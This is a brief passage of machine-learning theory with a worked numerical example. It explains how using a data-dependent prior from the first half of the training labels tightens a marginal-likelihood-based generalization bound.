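The same idea can tighten the bound. Suppose the first 5,000 of the 10,000 labels contribute 700 nats to the negative log marginal likelihood and the last 5,000 contribute 300. The posterior after the first half can serve as the prior for the second half, since it doesn't depend on the second half. Q is the same as before, but now n is 5,000 and the divergence is 300 nats. The bound falls from 9.6% to 6.1%, since slow learning on the first half no longer loosens it.
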